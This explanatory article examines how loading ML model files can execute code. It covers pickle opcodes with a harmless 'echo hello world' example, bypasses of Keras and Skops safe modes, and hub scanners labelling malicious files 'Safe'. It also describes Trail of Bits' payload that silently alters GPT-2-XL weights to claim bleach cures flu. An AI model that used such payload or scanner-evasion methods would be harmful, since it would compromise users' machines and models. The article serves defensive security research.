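# Security awareness among machine learning engineers: do they treat model files as data or as code?

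## How opening a model file can run a program

A trained machine learning model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. ML practitioners, meaning anyone who builds, trains, adapts or runs models, save the weights in a model file. They often share these files through a model hub, a website for publishing and downloading models. The company Hugging Face runs one of the most popular hubs. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report that it hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026.

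Some widely used model file formats store both numbers and instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries out those instructions when someone opens the file. An attacker who writes the instructions can run any program on that person's machine, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. The worry is that ML practitioners handle these files like photographs or spreadsheets, although opening one is more like running an installer from a stranger.

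### One line of Python

Take a person who wants to try a language model on her own computer. She installs Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models. After that a single line does the work, as in this example from Hugging Face's *Loading models*:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf", device_map="auto")
```

The library downloads the weights from the hub, along with a short configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. It picks the Python class that fits the configuration and builds a model of the right shape, filled with random numbers. Then it reads the trained weights from the disk and replaces the random numbers with them. To the engineer, this looks like opening a document.

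Reading the weights is the step that matters for security. The library has to turn the bytes in a file into objects in memory, a process called deserialization. How it does this depends on the format the model's publisher uploaded. If the repository has weights in safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and simple metadata, the library uses those. But PyTorch, the framework on which many of these models run, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. She can type the same line of code in both cases.

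A PyTorch file, which usually ends in `.pt` or `.pth`, is a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the raw numbers are normally in a separate folder, next to `data.pkl`, a pickle that records how to assemble the numbers into a model. The security risk comes from the pickle.

### What a pickle does when it loads

In comments in Python's source code, its developers define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is a small interpreter inside Python that runs a list of instructions in order and keeps objects in a pile called the stack. Most instructions add a simple object to the stack, such as an integer or an empty list, or combine objects already there into a larger one. The pickle machine's language has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. When the interpreter reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack.

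Two instructions, GLOBAL and REDUCE, together let the file call outside functions. GLOBAL gives the names of a module and something in it, and the interpreter imports the module and puts the named object on the stack. That object can be any function the Python installation can find. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

The manual page for Python's *pickle* has a complete example, small enough to read by eye. With its line breaks written out, the whole file is this:

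```
cos
system
(S'echo hello world'
tR.
```

The interpreter goes through it as follows:

1. `c` is GLOBAL. The interpreter reads the two names after it, `os` and `system`, and fetches `os.system`, a standard function that hands a command to the operating system.
2. `(` puts a marker on the stack, and `S` puts the text `echo hello world` above it.
3. `t` gathers everything above the marker into a tuple, which is Python's term for a fixed list. This one has a single item.
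4. `R` is REDUCE. The interpreter calls `os.system` with the text, and the operating system prints "hello world".
5. `.` is STOP.

The person who loads the file gets back the number 0 as the loaded object, because `os.system` returns 0 when a command succeeds. The file could have run any other command in the same way.

A real attack would also deliver the model, so that nothing seems wrong. A demonstration in *Never a dill moment*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, comes closer to that. The firm's engineers saved a short list as a pickle and used their own tool, Fickling, to insert a command that prints "Hello World!". When they loaded the altered file, Python printed the greeting and then the intact list.

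Python's loading function returns only when the interpreter has reached STOP, and by then the interpreter has made every call in the file. Inserted code therefore runs before the person has a model to use or test, so loading a file to inspect it before making predictions does not protect them. Python's own command for displaying a pickle, `python -m pickle`, also loads the file and so runs any inserted code. For files from untrusted sources, the manual recommends `python -m pickletools`, which lists the instructions without executing them.

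Ordinary pickle files need the two dangerous instructions. Pickle has dedicated instructions for numbers, strings and lists, but it can't have one for every class a programmer might define. Instead, a class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and some arguments, and calling the function with those arguments recreates the object. Even a plain string of bytes is handled this way in the oldest versions of the format, where the pickle names a text-encoding function and the interpreter calls it. A malicious pickle has the same form but names a harmful function, so restricted loaders check each name against a list of permitted ones.

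Pickle also stores functions by name only, without their code. The attacker's file therefore doesn't need to contain anything that looks like a virus, because it can call functions already in the victim's Python installation. If the named function is `exec`, which runs any Python text, the argument can be a program of any length, so the pickle language's lack of loops and arithmetic offers no protection.

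That program runs with the permissions of the person who loaded the file, so it can read whatever that person can. On a research machine, this may include unpublished models and the passwords to a computing cluster. Trail of Bits built a PyTorch model that, when loaded, lists the files in the current directory and sends them to a remote server.

The code can also alter the model itself. In *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, Trail of Bits added a payload to a file holding GPT-2-XL, an older language model. When the file was loaded, the payload changed a small part of the weights so that the model would output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. Such a payload can add less than 0.1% to the size of the pickle, and because it changes the weights in memory, comparing the model on disk before and after loading reveals nothing. Attacks on what a model learns or outputs are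 usually called adversarial machine learning, and researchers mostly study them separately from attacks on the computer, but here an attack on the computer leads to an attack on the model.

Python's developers put a warning near the top of the pickle manual page that begins: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." They tell readers never to load a pickle that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with, and they suggest JSON, a plain text format, for such data. Loading untrusted JSON does not in itself let anyone run code. Earlier versions of Python had some checks on which functions a pickle could call, but the developers removed them in version 2.3, in 2003. Their comments call this the "abandonment of any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe.

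The warning took longer to reach the teaching material. In August 2013 a user complained on Python's bug tracker, in *Tutorial recommends pickle module without any warning of insecurity*, that the official tutorial recommended pickle to beginners and even mentioned sending pickles over a network, but didn't warn of the danger. A newcomer using the tutorial then could have learned to use pickle correctly without ever seeing the warning.

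### Python files that travel with the model

A format that holds only numbers prevents a model file from running a program through pickle. Programs can still run another way, because weights need code to do the calculation. For an established architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations in a model), the Transformers library already includes that code, and the configuration file only supplies sizes and settings.

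This arrangement does not work for new architectures. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of researchers who invent a variant of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a new way of encoding each word's position. A configuration file cannot select a calculation that the library does not contain. The researchers can ship their Python code with the weights or leave each user to reimplement the architecture from the paper, which few would do.

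Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows publishers how to use the first option, with an image classifier as the example. They upload two Python files, one defining the model's layers and the other its configuration. An entry called `auto_map` in the model's configuration links the library's general loading commands to the classes in those files. When a user adds `trust_remote_code=True` to the line that loads the model, Transformers downloads the Python files, imports them and runs them like any of her other programs. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose repository includes a Python file for its configuration. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, has a similar setting named `trust_repo`.

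A pickle can run code without the user having agreed to anything, but someone has to type this remote code flag, and its name describes what they are deciding. That difference matters a good deal for questions about awareness. However, GitLab's advisory database lists a flaw, fixed in version 5.3.0 of Transformers, that let a repository run its code regardless of the flag.

A user who sets the flag accepts whatever Python code the loader finds in the repository, by default in its latest version. The owner may later change the files, or an attacker may take over the owner's trusted account and change them. Hugging Face therefore advises users to pin a revision by adding the identifier of one exact version to the loading line. Pinning protects against later changes, but not against code that was already malicious when the user pinned it.

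### What each format can hold

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) sort formats by whether the file describes the model as data or stores Python objects that carry code, and by whether it can restore a whole model alone or needs the architecture from elsewhere. The table covers the formats and loading modes practitioners are most likely to meet. Keras is a library for building neural networks, ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks, and GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers.

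| Format or mode | What it can hold | What the user trusts when loading |
|---|---|---|
| Full pickle | Any Python object, with calls to any function Python can import | Everyone who wrote the file or could have changed it |
| Weights-only loading in PyTorch | Weights and a few simple types, still inside a pickle | PyTorch's restricted interpreter and its list of permitted functions; separately, the source of the model's code |
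| Keras with `safe_mode` | Architecture, weights and training settings, without layers that embed raw Python code | Keras's checks on the classes and functions that the file names |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of predefined operations | The program that runs the graph, and any add-on libraries of operations |
| safetensors | Arrays of numbers and simple metadata | The code that parses the file; separately, the source of the model's code |
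| GGUF | Weights, plus metadata such as the vocabulary and a template for prompts | The program that parses the file and fills in the template |

Weights-only loading is a way of opening a file, so the same `.pt` file can be dangerous under one setting and fairly harmless under another. PyTorch has used the safer setting by default since version 2.6. With safetensors, the protection comes from the file format, which has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nothing to misuse in the way that the "hello world" file misuses REDUCE. Under Hugging Face's specification, a safetensors file consists of eight bytes that give the length of a header, the header itself in JSON, and then raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page mentions a 100 MB limit on the header, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

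The options in the rows in between rely on checks, which can fail. Digregorio and colleagues bypassed `safe_mode` in Keras, and OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a memory flaw in weights-only loading. PyTorch's developers rank their own options in much the same order. In PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as of version 2.6.0, they call safetensors the safest option and the most restricted in what it supports. They consider weights-only loading secure as far as they know, but with a larger attack surface, and tell users never to open an untrusted file with weights-only loading turned off.

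Digregorio and colleagues rightly insist that restrictive formats have a drawback. When a file holds only weights, the user has to trust the code that goes with it instead. If the stranger who supplied the weights also supplies that code, through the remote code flag, the safetensors format gives the user very little protection.

The same policy states in bold type that "Pytorch models are programs". That is a sound rule of thumb for files from strangers, but taken literally it is too broad to apply to every format in the table. A practitioner who regards a safetensors file as inert is right about the file, but regarding a pickle from an unknown account the same way is a serious mistake. It is therefore useful to find out whether practitioners distinguish between the two.

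### Three claims about practitioners

The suspicion that ML practitioners are careless with model files contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the next.

The simplest claim is that practitioners treat model files as inert. The most direct evidence is records of what people load and with which settings, but the use of pickle alone proves little. Python warns against unpickling data from untrusted sources, and a researcher who reopens a file she saved on her own machine takes little risk. Records of people loading files from others are more informative.

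Another claim is that academic training is a cause of this behaviour, presumably because researchers write code to get a result, share it with colleagues and seldom have to think about an attacker. But other explanations also fit. The 2013 tutorial would have misled a self-taught programmer as easily as a doctoral student. Trail of Bits says, without giving figures, that many users of machine learning have no background in computer science, let alone computer security. If that is right, the problem is the training these users lack, not the training they received. Testing these explanations would require comparing people with and without an academic background who do similar work with the same tools.

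The most important claim in practice is that security training would change behaviour, which assumes that ignorance is the obstacle. If practitioners already understand the danger but go ahead because the model they need comes only as a pickle, they will learn nothing new from a course. Researchers could test the claim directly by observing how people load models before and after training and comparing them with untrained colleagues.

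All three share a difficulty, which is that most studies of practitioners' security knowledge cover adversarial machine learning, such as poisoned training data or inputs built to fool a classifier. Somebody can know a great deal about those attacks and still open a stranger's pickle file, or know little about them and still avoid opening it.

### Knowing, noticing and acting

People use "awareness" in this area to mean at least three things. Knowing means being able to explain that some model files run code and what to do about it. Noticing means realizing that the file at hand is one of them. Acting means taking a precaution, such as looking for a safetensors version, leaving the remote code flag off, or opening the file in an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

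Suppose a doctoral student has taken a security course and knows how the REDUCE instruction works. She needs a model from an older paper as a baseline and downloads it from an author's personal page. When she tries to load it, PyTorch stops with an error. According to the message, loading will probably work if she sets `weights_only` to `False`, but this can result in arbitrary code execution, so she should do it only if she trusts the source. Her deadline is in two days and the paper's authors are respectable, so she changes the setting, and the model loads. She understood the risk and saw the warning, but went ahead anyway. She might reply that she did judge the source, and she would be partly right, but she judged only the authors and never checked that the file was still the one they had uploaded.

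People can also load model files safely without knowing about the risk. A beginner who has never heard of pickle gets the restricted mode by default when calling the loading function in a current version of PyTorch.

These cases limit what any one kind of study can establish. A survey question that names the threat can measure whether respondents know about it, but not whether they would notice it without being prompted. A study of code measures what people do, so it will classify the beginner as careful and the student as careless.

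## A survey of how safe practitioners feel when loading models

The most direct test of whether ML practitioners see loading a model as risky is a survey from the Politecnico di Milano. Digregorio and colleagues included it in their paper classifying model file formats, which they first posted in September 2025 under the title *When Secure Isn't*. The team also searched for flaws in some of the tools the survey covers, so readers can compare how safe people felt with how safe they were.

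The researchers recruited people through social media and by contacting professionals in academic and industrial machine learning. They did not reveal their interest in security, because they wanted to see which concerns people had without being prompted. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field, nine gave cybersecurity, and 11 worked in related fields such as data science and robotics. On average, participants rated their expertise in machine learning at 3.47 out of 5.

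### Four loading scripts

Respondents read four short Python scripts, each of which loads a shared model, and rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10. They also marked their concerns about each one, with options that included arbitrary code execution. Two of the scripts use Keras and differ only in whether `safe_mode` is on, a setting meant to refuse layers with embedded Python code, which Keras calls Lambda layers. The other two use PyTorch and differ in whether `weights_only` is on. For the script with `weights_only` on, the researchers added that the user would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code.

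| Script | Mean comfort (1 to 10) | Worried about code execution (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

The first row suggests that practitioners have some idea that a model file can run code. Forty-four respondents worried, and even if they included all nine security specialists, 35 of the 44 non-specialists (80%) worried too.

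The two scripts with protection off are about equally dangerous. With `safe_mode=False`, Keras loads Lambda layers with whatever code they contain, and with `weights_only=False`, PyTorch unpickles the file without restrictions. Yet 16 more respondents worried about the Keras script, so at least 16 marked code execution as a concern for Keras but missed it for PyTorch.

The names of the settings probably explain much of this. Someone who has never used Keras can tell from `safe_mode=False` that a protection is off, but `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the model to load and doesn't suggest a security risk. These 16 people seem to have known about the danger in general but failed to notice it in a PyTorch file.

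Some of them may instead have known very little, seen that something called "safe" was off, and chosen the most serious risk listed. The survey can't rule this out. The PyTorch figure of 28 out of 53 is probably closer to the share who recognise the danger without such a strong hint. Even that may be too high, because respondents only had to recognise code execution in a list rather than think of it themselves.

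When the protections were on, the order reversed, and respondents felt more comfortable with Keras than with PyTorch. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that respondents saw having to bring in the model's code separately as an extra risk. If so, the 13 who still worried about PyTorch had a good reason. The rise in comfort for Keras, from 4.5 to 7.8, doesn't have this complication, because the two Keras scripts differ by only one word.

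Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploaded files for malware and dangerous pickles.

### Six flaws behind the reassuring names

To check whether this confidence was justified, the team examined the loading code of Keras and Skops by hand. Skops is a library for saving models built with scikit-learn, a popular toolkit for methods such as regression and decision trees. Hugging Face introduced it in 2022. Its developers describe it as "secure persistence" but warn that it is still under development and may have unresolved security problems.

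Keras and Skops are both meant to restore a complete model safely by describing it in JSON instead of storing it as a pickle. The loader fetches and uses the Python classes and functions named in the description, so safety depends on how strictly it checks those names. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in these checks and the code around them, three in each library. Each flaw let an attacker run arbitrary code when someone loaded a file.

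A `.keras` file lists the model's layers by name. The loader should have accepted only layers, but it made no further checks if a name belonged to an ordinary Python function. The researchers listed `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function that starts other programs, as if it were a layer, and Keras ran their command while building the model. Keras's developers responded in version 3.9 by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

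The researchers got around this too, using functions inside the trusted modules. Their file calls one of Keras's internal functions to switch safe mode off, even if the user has switched it on, and then calls Keras's loading function, which now has no protection. The developers tightened the checks again and blocked several internal functions by name.

The third flaw in Keras was simple to exploit. Keras still loads models in an older format called HDF5, and for these files it accepted `safe_mode=True` but ignored it, without a warning or an error. The documentation stated that the setting applied only to the newer format. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the public advisory for this flaw, describes how the person who reported it asked several colleagues, all cybersecurity researchers, what they would expect when loading such a file with safe mode on. None expected Keras to ignore the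 setting, even after reading the documentation. This was an informal question to a few people, but their work should make them more alert to such risks than most users.

Skops relies more openly on the user's judgement. Before loading a file, the user calls a function that lists any types in it that Skops does not already trust, then decides whether to approve them. Two of the flaws let an attacker put a harmless-looking name on that list. In one, the user could see `builtins.int`, Python's integer type, while the file used a chain of attributes to reach functions that run any code. In the other, the list could show `sklearn.SGDRegressor.call`, which looks like part of a standard regression model, but Skops ignored the first part of the name and ran `operator.call`, a function that calls any other function. Even a careful user who knew scikit-learn well would have had no reason to refuse.

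The remaining flaw was in the Skops code that generates a model card, the page that documents a model. This code silently fell back on joblib, a loader based on pickle. Skops now asks users for explicit confirmation before falling back on joblib.

### Google's reply

The team reported the Keras flaws to Google's open source security team. Google closed the report on HDF5 files as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The security team said it no longer considered `safe_mode` reliable enough to be a security boundary, and conceded that the name was perhaps a poor one. In a private exchange about one of the reports, it explained the principle behind this: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code."

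Google's team said it did not speak for the Keras developers, who took a different view. The developers accepted the report and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3. Google's team had therefore given up on safe mode as a defence while the Keras developers were still repairing it, and a user who saw only the setting's name in a line of code could not have known either fact.

Apache Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets, takes a position similar to Google's. Its documentation page *Spark ML Model Security* calls loading a model "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code". "Models are code" accurately describes Keras and Skops, but like PyTorch's similar rule, it is too broad for safetensors.

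Later vulnerability reports have mostly supported Google's pessimism about safe mode. *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), published in April by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another way to run code in Keras 3.13.0 despite `safe_mode=True`. The attacker's `.keras` file points to a second model in TensorFlow's own format, which Keras loads without checking. Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026), reported in July, concerns Keras 3.14.0, which skips the check on Lambda layers if safe mode has no value. This is the default when a program rebuilds a layer directly from its configuration.

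The respondents had some reason to feel safer with safe mode on. It stops an attacker from simply putting code in a Lambda layer, so the attacker needs a flaw that the developers have not yet fixed, or a victim who has not installed the fix. Before the Milan team's work, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had no entry for `safe_mode` or the `.keras` format, so a respondent who checked would have found nothing. The empty record was somewhat misleading, because Keras's developers fixed a related problem in January 2025 without publishing an advisory. Someone had reported that problem to a bug bounty platform almost a year earlier, apparently to no effect.

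The respondents were right to feel safer, but they became too confident. Only eight of 53 still worried about code execution with `safe_mode` on, although Google's security team tells people not to rely on that setting. They may have taken it for a guarantee, as its name suggests, when it was only a set of checks.

### How Hugging Face labelled the malicious files

The team then tested whether 39 respondents were right to trust Hugging Face's scanners. With the company's permission, they uploaded a working attack for each of the six flaws, which had been public for several weeks. Every attack opened a command shell on the victim's computer, and the researchers disguised none of them. For comparison, they also uploaded ordinary Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one or none.

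At the time, four scanners inspected the files: Picklescan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face displayed the most severe of their results. ClamAV found nothing, as the researchers expected, since it isn't built to detect this kind of attack.

Protect AI's scanner caught the first Keras flaw, for which the company had recently added a rule, but JFrog's missed it. Both scanners flagged harmless Lambda layers. Protect AI's also passed a `.keras` file whose Lambda layer opened a shell, which suggests that its rule was a poor indicator of what the layer did. JFrog's scanner recognised the malicious layers. It never returned a result for the second Keras flaw, and the file stayed in its queue even after the researchers uploaded it again.

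Picklescan's results depended on the file's extension. It classed a malicious pickle ending in `.skops` as "not a pickle", but flagged the same file when the researchers renamed it with an extension such as `.pkl` or `.pt`.

The worst results were for the two attacks in Skops's own format. None of the scanners supported that format, but Protect AI's tool returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model". Because no scanner had flagged either file, Hugging Face labelled both "Safe". A practitioner who sensibly checked the label before downloading would have been worse informed than one who saw no label.

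This is partly a problem of reporting, because a scanner that can't read a file could return "not checked". In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source scanners on pickle and PyTorch files they had built themselves, grouped into 135 families, each known to be malicious or benign. ModelScan, a tool from Protect AI, was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 families, or 49.6%. It left 48 of the 70 malicious families undecided. If a hub treated undecided files as clean, it would appear that ModelScan had approved those 48 families.

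The other two scanners in that test, ModelAudit and Fickling, detected all 48, but ModelAudit also flagged 60 of 65 harmless families, and Fickling flagged all 50 that it could analyse. Lan and colleagues point out that such a warning can be reasonable, since the harmless files used constructs that could also run code. Even so, a practitioner who sees a warning on almost every file will soon stop reading the warnings. The files were artificial, so these rates don't carry over to a real hub.

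In October 2025, Hugging Face added another scanning service, VirusTotal. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues in Milan doubt that more scanners of the same type will be enough. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), they argue that existing tools mostly look for known tricks and so tend to miss new ones. They propose instead running the model under observation and raising an alarm if it does something a model has no need to do, such as starting another program. Their prototype made no observed errors on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks, but this doesn't establish whether it would do as well against attackers who know how it works.

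### Security specialists and everyone else

With safe mode on, four of the nine security specialists (44%) still worried about code execution, compared with four of the 44 other respondents (9%). If people's field had nothing to do with their answer, the probability of a difference at least this extreme would be about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

This may well be evidence that a security background makes people more sceptical of reassuring names, but the groups are tiny, and the comparison was prompted by the published counts rather than planned in advance. If one of the four worried specialists had answered differently, the probability would have been about 0.09, which most researchers would not treat as a finding. The team has published the raw responses, and a useful next step would be to check whether specialists also stood out on the PyTorch scripts.

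Even taken at face value, the difference has limits. Five of the nine specialists did not worry about code execution with safe mode on, and the experts in the HDF5 anecdote expected the setting to have an effect when it had none. A security background may make people more suspicious, but they can still be unaware of a check that a particular library fails to make. The comparison also doesn't show whether academic training makes people careless, since both groups can include people with and without doctorates.

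### How much weight the answers can bear

The percentages are rough because only 53 people responded. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share who worry with safe mode on could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 27%. The sample was not random, because respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media or hearing from the researchers directly. Digregorio and colleagues call the results indicative and do not claim that they represent the wider community. About one respondent in six was a security specialist, which is surely a higher share than among practitioners at large, so the survey probably overstates how many people recognise the danger.

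The shift between the two Keras scripts is much harder to attribute to the sample, because the same people judged both and at least 36 of them stopped worrying about code execution when `False` became `True`. A different group might well have given different totals, but it would be surprising if the name had no effect on them.

A more serious objection is that the questions hinted at their purpose. The researchers did not disclose their interest in security, but a respondent who sees two scripts that differ only in whether `safe_mode` is on can easily guess what the question is about. Code execution also appeared in the answer options. Someone copying a loading line from a tutorial gets neither hint. The question about hubs was similarly leading, because it presented the scanners as a benefit without mentioning that they can miss threats.

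Comfort is also vague. Nobody had told the respondents to think about security, so some may have rated the PyTorch scripts lower because supplying the model's definition separately is a nuisance. The counts of people who worried about code execution are therefore a better measure, although they depend on which options the survey listed.

Most respondents recognised that loading a model can run code when the setting suggested it, and many stopped worrying when another word reassured them, so plain ignorance is probably not the main explanation for their answers. A course that only taught such people that some model files are programs would tell them little new. They would gain more from learning what `safe_mode` and a "Safe" label check, and that `weights_only=False` in PyTorch is as dangerous as the more alarming-sounding setting in Keras.

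However, none of the respondents had to load anything. Someone who rates a script's safety 4 out of 10 may still run it if there is no other copy of the model, and someone who rates it 9 may be imagining an isolated machine with nothing on it to steal.

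## What 3.5 million Kaggle files show about researchers' habits

Published code is more direct evidence of what people do than a survey, and Kaggle, a website owned by Google, has an unusually large collection of such code. Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions and lets anyone write and run notebooks (documents that combine code, text and results) on its computers. In 2023 it released the code of its public notebooks as a dataset.

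In *Analyzing the Security of Machine Learning Research Code* (2023), NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, analysed about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people had run on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023. All of this code predates PyTorch's switch to weights-only loading by default, so it may not reflect current habits.

### What the tools could detect

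The team read some of the code by hand but relied mainly on two open-source tools. TruffleHog searches files for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and tests whether they still work. The team counted only working credentials, each of them once. TruffleHog misses kinds of credentials it isn't designed to detect, but the ones it confirms are real.

The team converted the notebooks to Python files and scanned them with Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. They applied 162 rules, some from Trail of Bits. Semgrep can find lines of code that are able to load a pickle, but those lines rarely show who made the pickle.

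The choice of rules also affects which problem looks most common. NVIDIA's team called insecure deserialization the most prevalent risk, but conceded that having more rules for it would produce more findings. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* lists the firm's first 11 rules for machine learning code, five of which flag the risk of arbitrary code execution.

### Pickle under other names

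The team counted nine direct imports of ONNX and almost 5,000 of the pickle module, which put pickle among the 50 most imported modules. It also found over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through pandas (for tables), NumPy (for arrays) or joblib (often used for scikit-learn models). Someone who calls `joblib.load` never types the word "pickle", so even a person who has learned to avoid pickle may not notice that she is using it.

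The contrast between 5,000 and nine is weaker evidence of poor security habits than it looks. ONNX stores only models, while people also use pickle for tables, lists and half-finished results. They can export a PyTorch model to ONNX without importing the `onnx` package, too. We can't learn much about downloaded models from the 45,000 cases, because they exclude PyTorch's own loading function, for which NVIDIA gives no separate figure.

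The 45,000 cases affect at most about 1.3% of the files. The files also aren't independent, because Kaggle keeps successive saved versions of a notebook. A single user who saved the same notebook 40 times could account for 40 of the cases. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) analysed a later edition of the dataset and found about 5.4 million saved versions of 1.5 million notebooks. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how a team preparing training data for a code-writing model reduced 3.6 million Kaggle notebooks to 580,000, mostly by removing near-duplicates.

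The import counts may also be incomplete. NVIDIA's team found no imports of TextAttack or the other common libraries for testing models against adversarial machine learning, which is a different threat from code execution. But Bönisch and Losaria list TextAttack among the packages in competition notebooks. Their data run to June 2025, so newer notebooks may explain the difference.

### One flagged line

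NVIDIA's team gives this line from a notebook as an example of insecure deserialization:

```python
feature = np.load(feature_dir + fileName + '.npy', allow_pickle=True)
```

The function `np.load` reads a NumPy array from a file. Most arrays hold only numbers, but NumPy also allows arrays of arbitrary Python objects, which it stores with pickle. Up to version 1.16.0, NumPy loaded such arrays by default. Its developers changed this after a vulnerability report in 2019, and users now have to set `allow_pickle=True` to load them.

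This user did so inside a loop that loaded the files in a folder one after another. One malicious file in the folder would be enough for an attack, even if the user never chose to open that particular file. If the features were plain numbers, the setting was also unnecessary. Without it, NumPy would still have loaded the numbers and would have stopped with an error at the first pickle.

The user may have needed the setting because her arrays contained Python objects. She may instead have added it to get rid of a NumPy error message, or copied the line from someone else's notebook. In either of those cases, she may not have known what it permits.

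Trail of Bits' rule for this function can't distinguish these cases. It matches every call to `numpy.load` in which `allow_pickle` is `True` or a positive number, which Python treats as true. Semgrep would flag the line even if the user had created every file in the folder herself.

### Who made the file

Reopening one's own pickle file carries little risk, even though the same function would open a stranger's. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) examined code that researchers had released with papers at four leading security conferences. Two of the programs save the results of slow calculations in a pickle, called a cache, and reopen it instead of repeating them.

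One of these programs checks whether a system meets a specification that the user supplies as a file. It stores a cache next to that file, along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the specification. On the next run, it loads the cache before comparing the checksum, so any malicious code in the cache runs before the check. Research groups often share such specifications as benchmarks. An attacker could publish an ordinary-looking benchmark with a malicious cache beside it, and the code would run on the computer of anyone who used both.

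The other program uses the same functions but sets the cache file's name itself, and in normal use it never calls the code that would read an outsider's cache. Rani and Rossow recommend tidying this up but don't consider it a plausible route for an attack.

They reviewed 250 warnings in this way, five for each of the 50 most widespread types, including many that had nothing to do with pickle. They judged 138 to be false alarms, 102 to be unsafe practices with no demonstrated route for an attacker, and only ten (4%) to be plausible risks. That percentage should not be applied to Kaggle, where the code and the mix of warnings are different, but it is a good reason not to assume that all 45,000 flagged calls are dangerous.

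However, NVIDIA's team found no case of someone loading a stored object or model from a source that would be easy to hijack or alter in transit. Google's Safe Browsing service, which lists dangerous websites, also flagged no web address in the dataset for malware or social engineering.

That is reassuring, because a Kaggle dataset is hard to intercept on its way to a notebook, but a stranger may have uploaded it with a malicious pickle inside. The StarCoder 2 team found that 42% of the notebooks were associated with a Kaggle dataset, which could belong to the notebook's author, a competition's organisers or somebody else. Comparing the owner of each dataset with the author of the notebook would show how many of the flagged calls opened other people's files. NVIDIA reports no such comparison, so the figure of 45,000 shows how often people use pickle but not how often that use is risky.

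### Do researchers put speed first?

NVIDIA's team suggests that researchers have these habits because they care most about rapid experimentation and don't think of themselves as targets, since they usually aren't running services for customers. This is plausible, but the team inferred it from the code and reports no interviews with the people who wrote it.

All of the code ran in temporary environments on Kaggle's computers, isolated from the users' own machines, so a malicious pickle could do much less harm there than on a laptop that stores passwords. People who load pickles freely on Kaggle may therefore be more careful at work. The team accepts that the isolation may make people more negligent, but worries that habits formed in research carry over into products.

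Isolation does not make it safe to publish credentials. The team found over 140 different working credentials for services such as OpenAI, AWS and GitHub, stored in plain text in files that anyone could download, and reported them to Kaggle in August 2023. These leaks are better evidence than the pickle counts that some users weren't thinking about attackers, although a few may have forgotten the key was there. The leaks were also rare, at roughly one credential for every 25,000 files, though the count excludes any that had already stopped working.

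The claim about speed is easier to test. Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026), in *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, studied 265,363 notebooks submitted to Kaggle competitions. They used one tool that checks for general faults in Python code and another with 34 rules for data science and machine learning. If time pressure made people careless, notebooks submitted after a competition's deadline should have fewer faults, but they had nearly the same number per line as those submitted before it. Code quality is not the same as security, and people who submit late may be copying earlier work. Still, the result suggests that haste before a deadline is not the main problem, and habit would explain the faults at least as well.

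Kaggle also rewards only accurate predictions. Mignard and colleagues found almost no relation between general code quality and competition scores. Users with a strong competition record made fewer mistakes specific to machine learning than others did, but slightly more general Python errors. That is what one would expect if people take care over the things that affect their score, which do not include loading files safely.

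However, competition can't explain most of the dataset. Mignard and colleagues could match only 414,129 (about 5%) of the 8 million notebooks on Kaggle in January 2026 to a competition entry.

Many of the people who wrote these files may also not be researchers. Kaggle grew from 4.2 million registered users in March 2020 to 13.3 million in May 2023, according to Bönisch and Losaria, who think many of the newcomers were people stuck at home during the pandemic who wanted to learn new skills. NVIDIA's team studied almost exactly the same period. The dataset therefore mixes the habits of professional researchers with those of beginners, and because the team did not separate them, it can't show whether an academic background makes people less careful.

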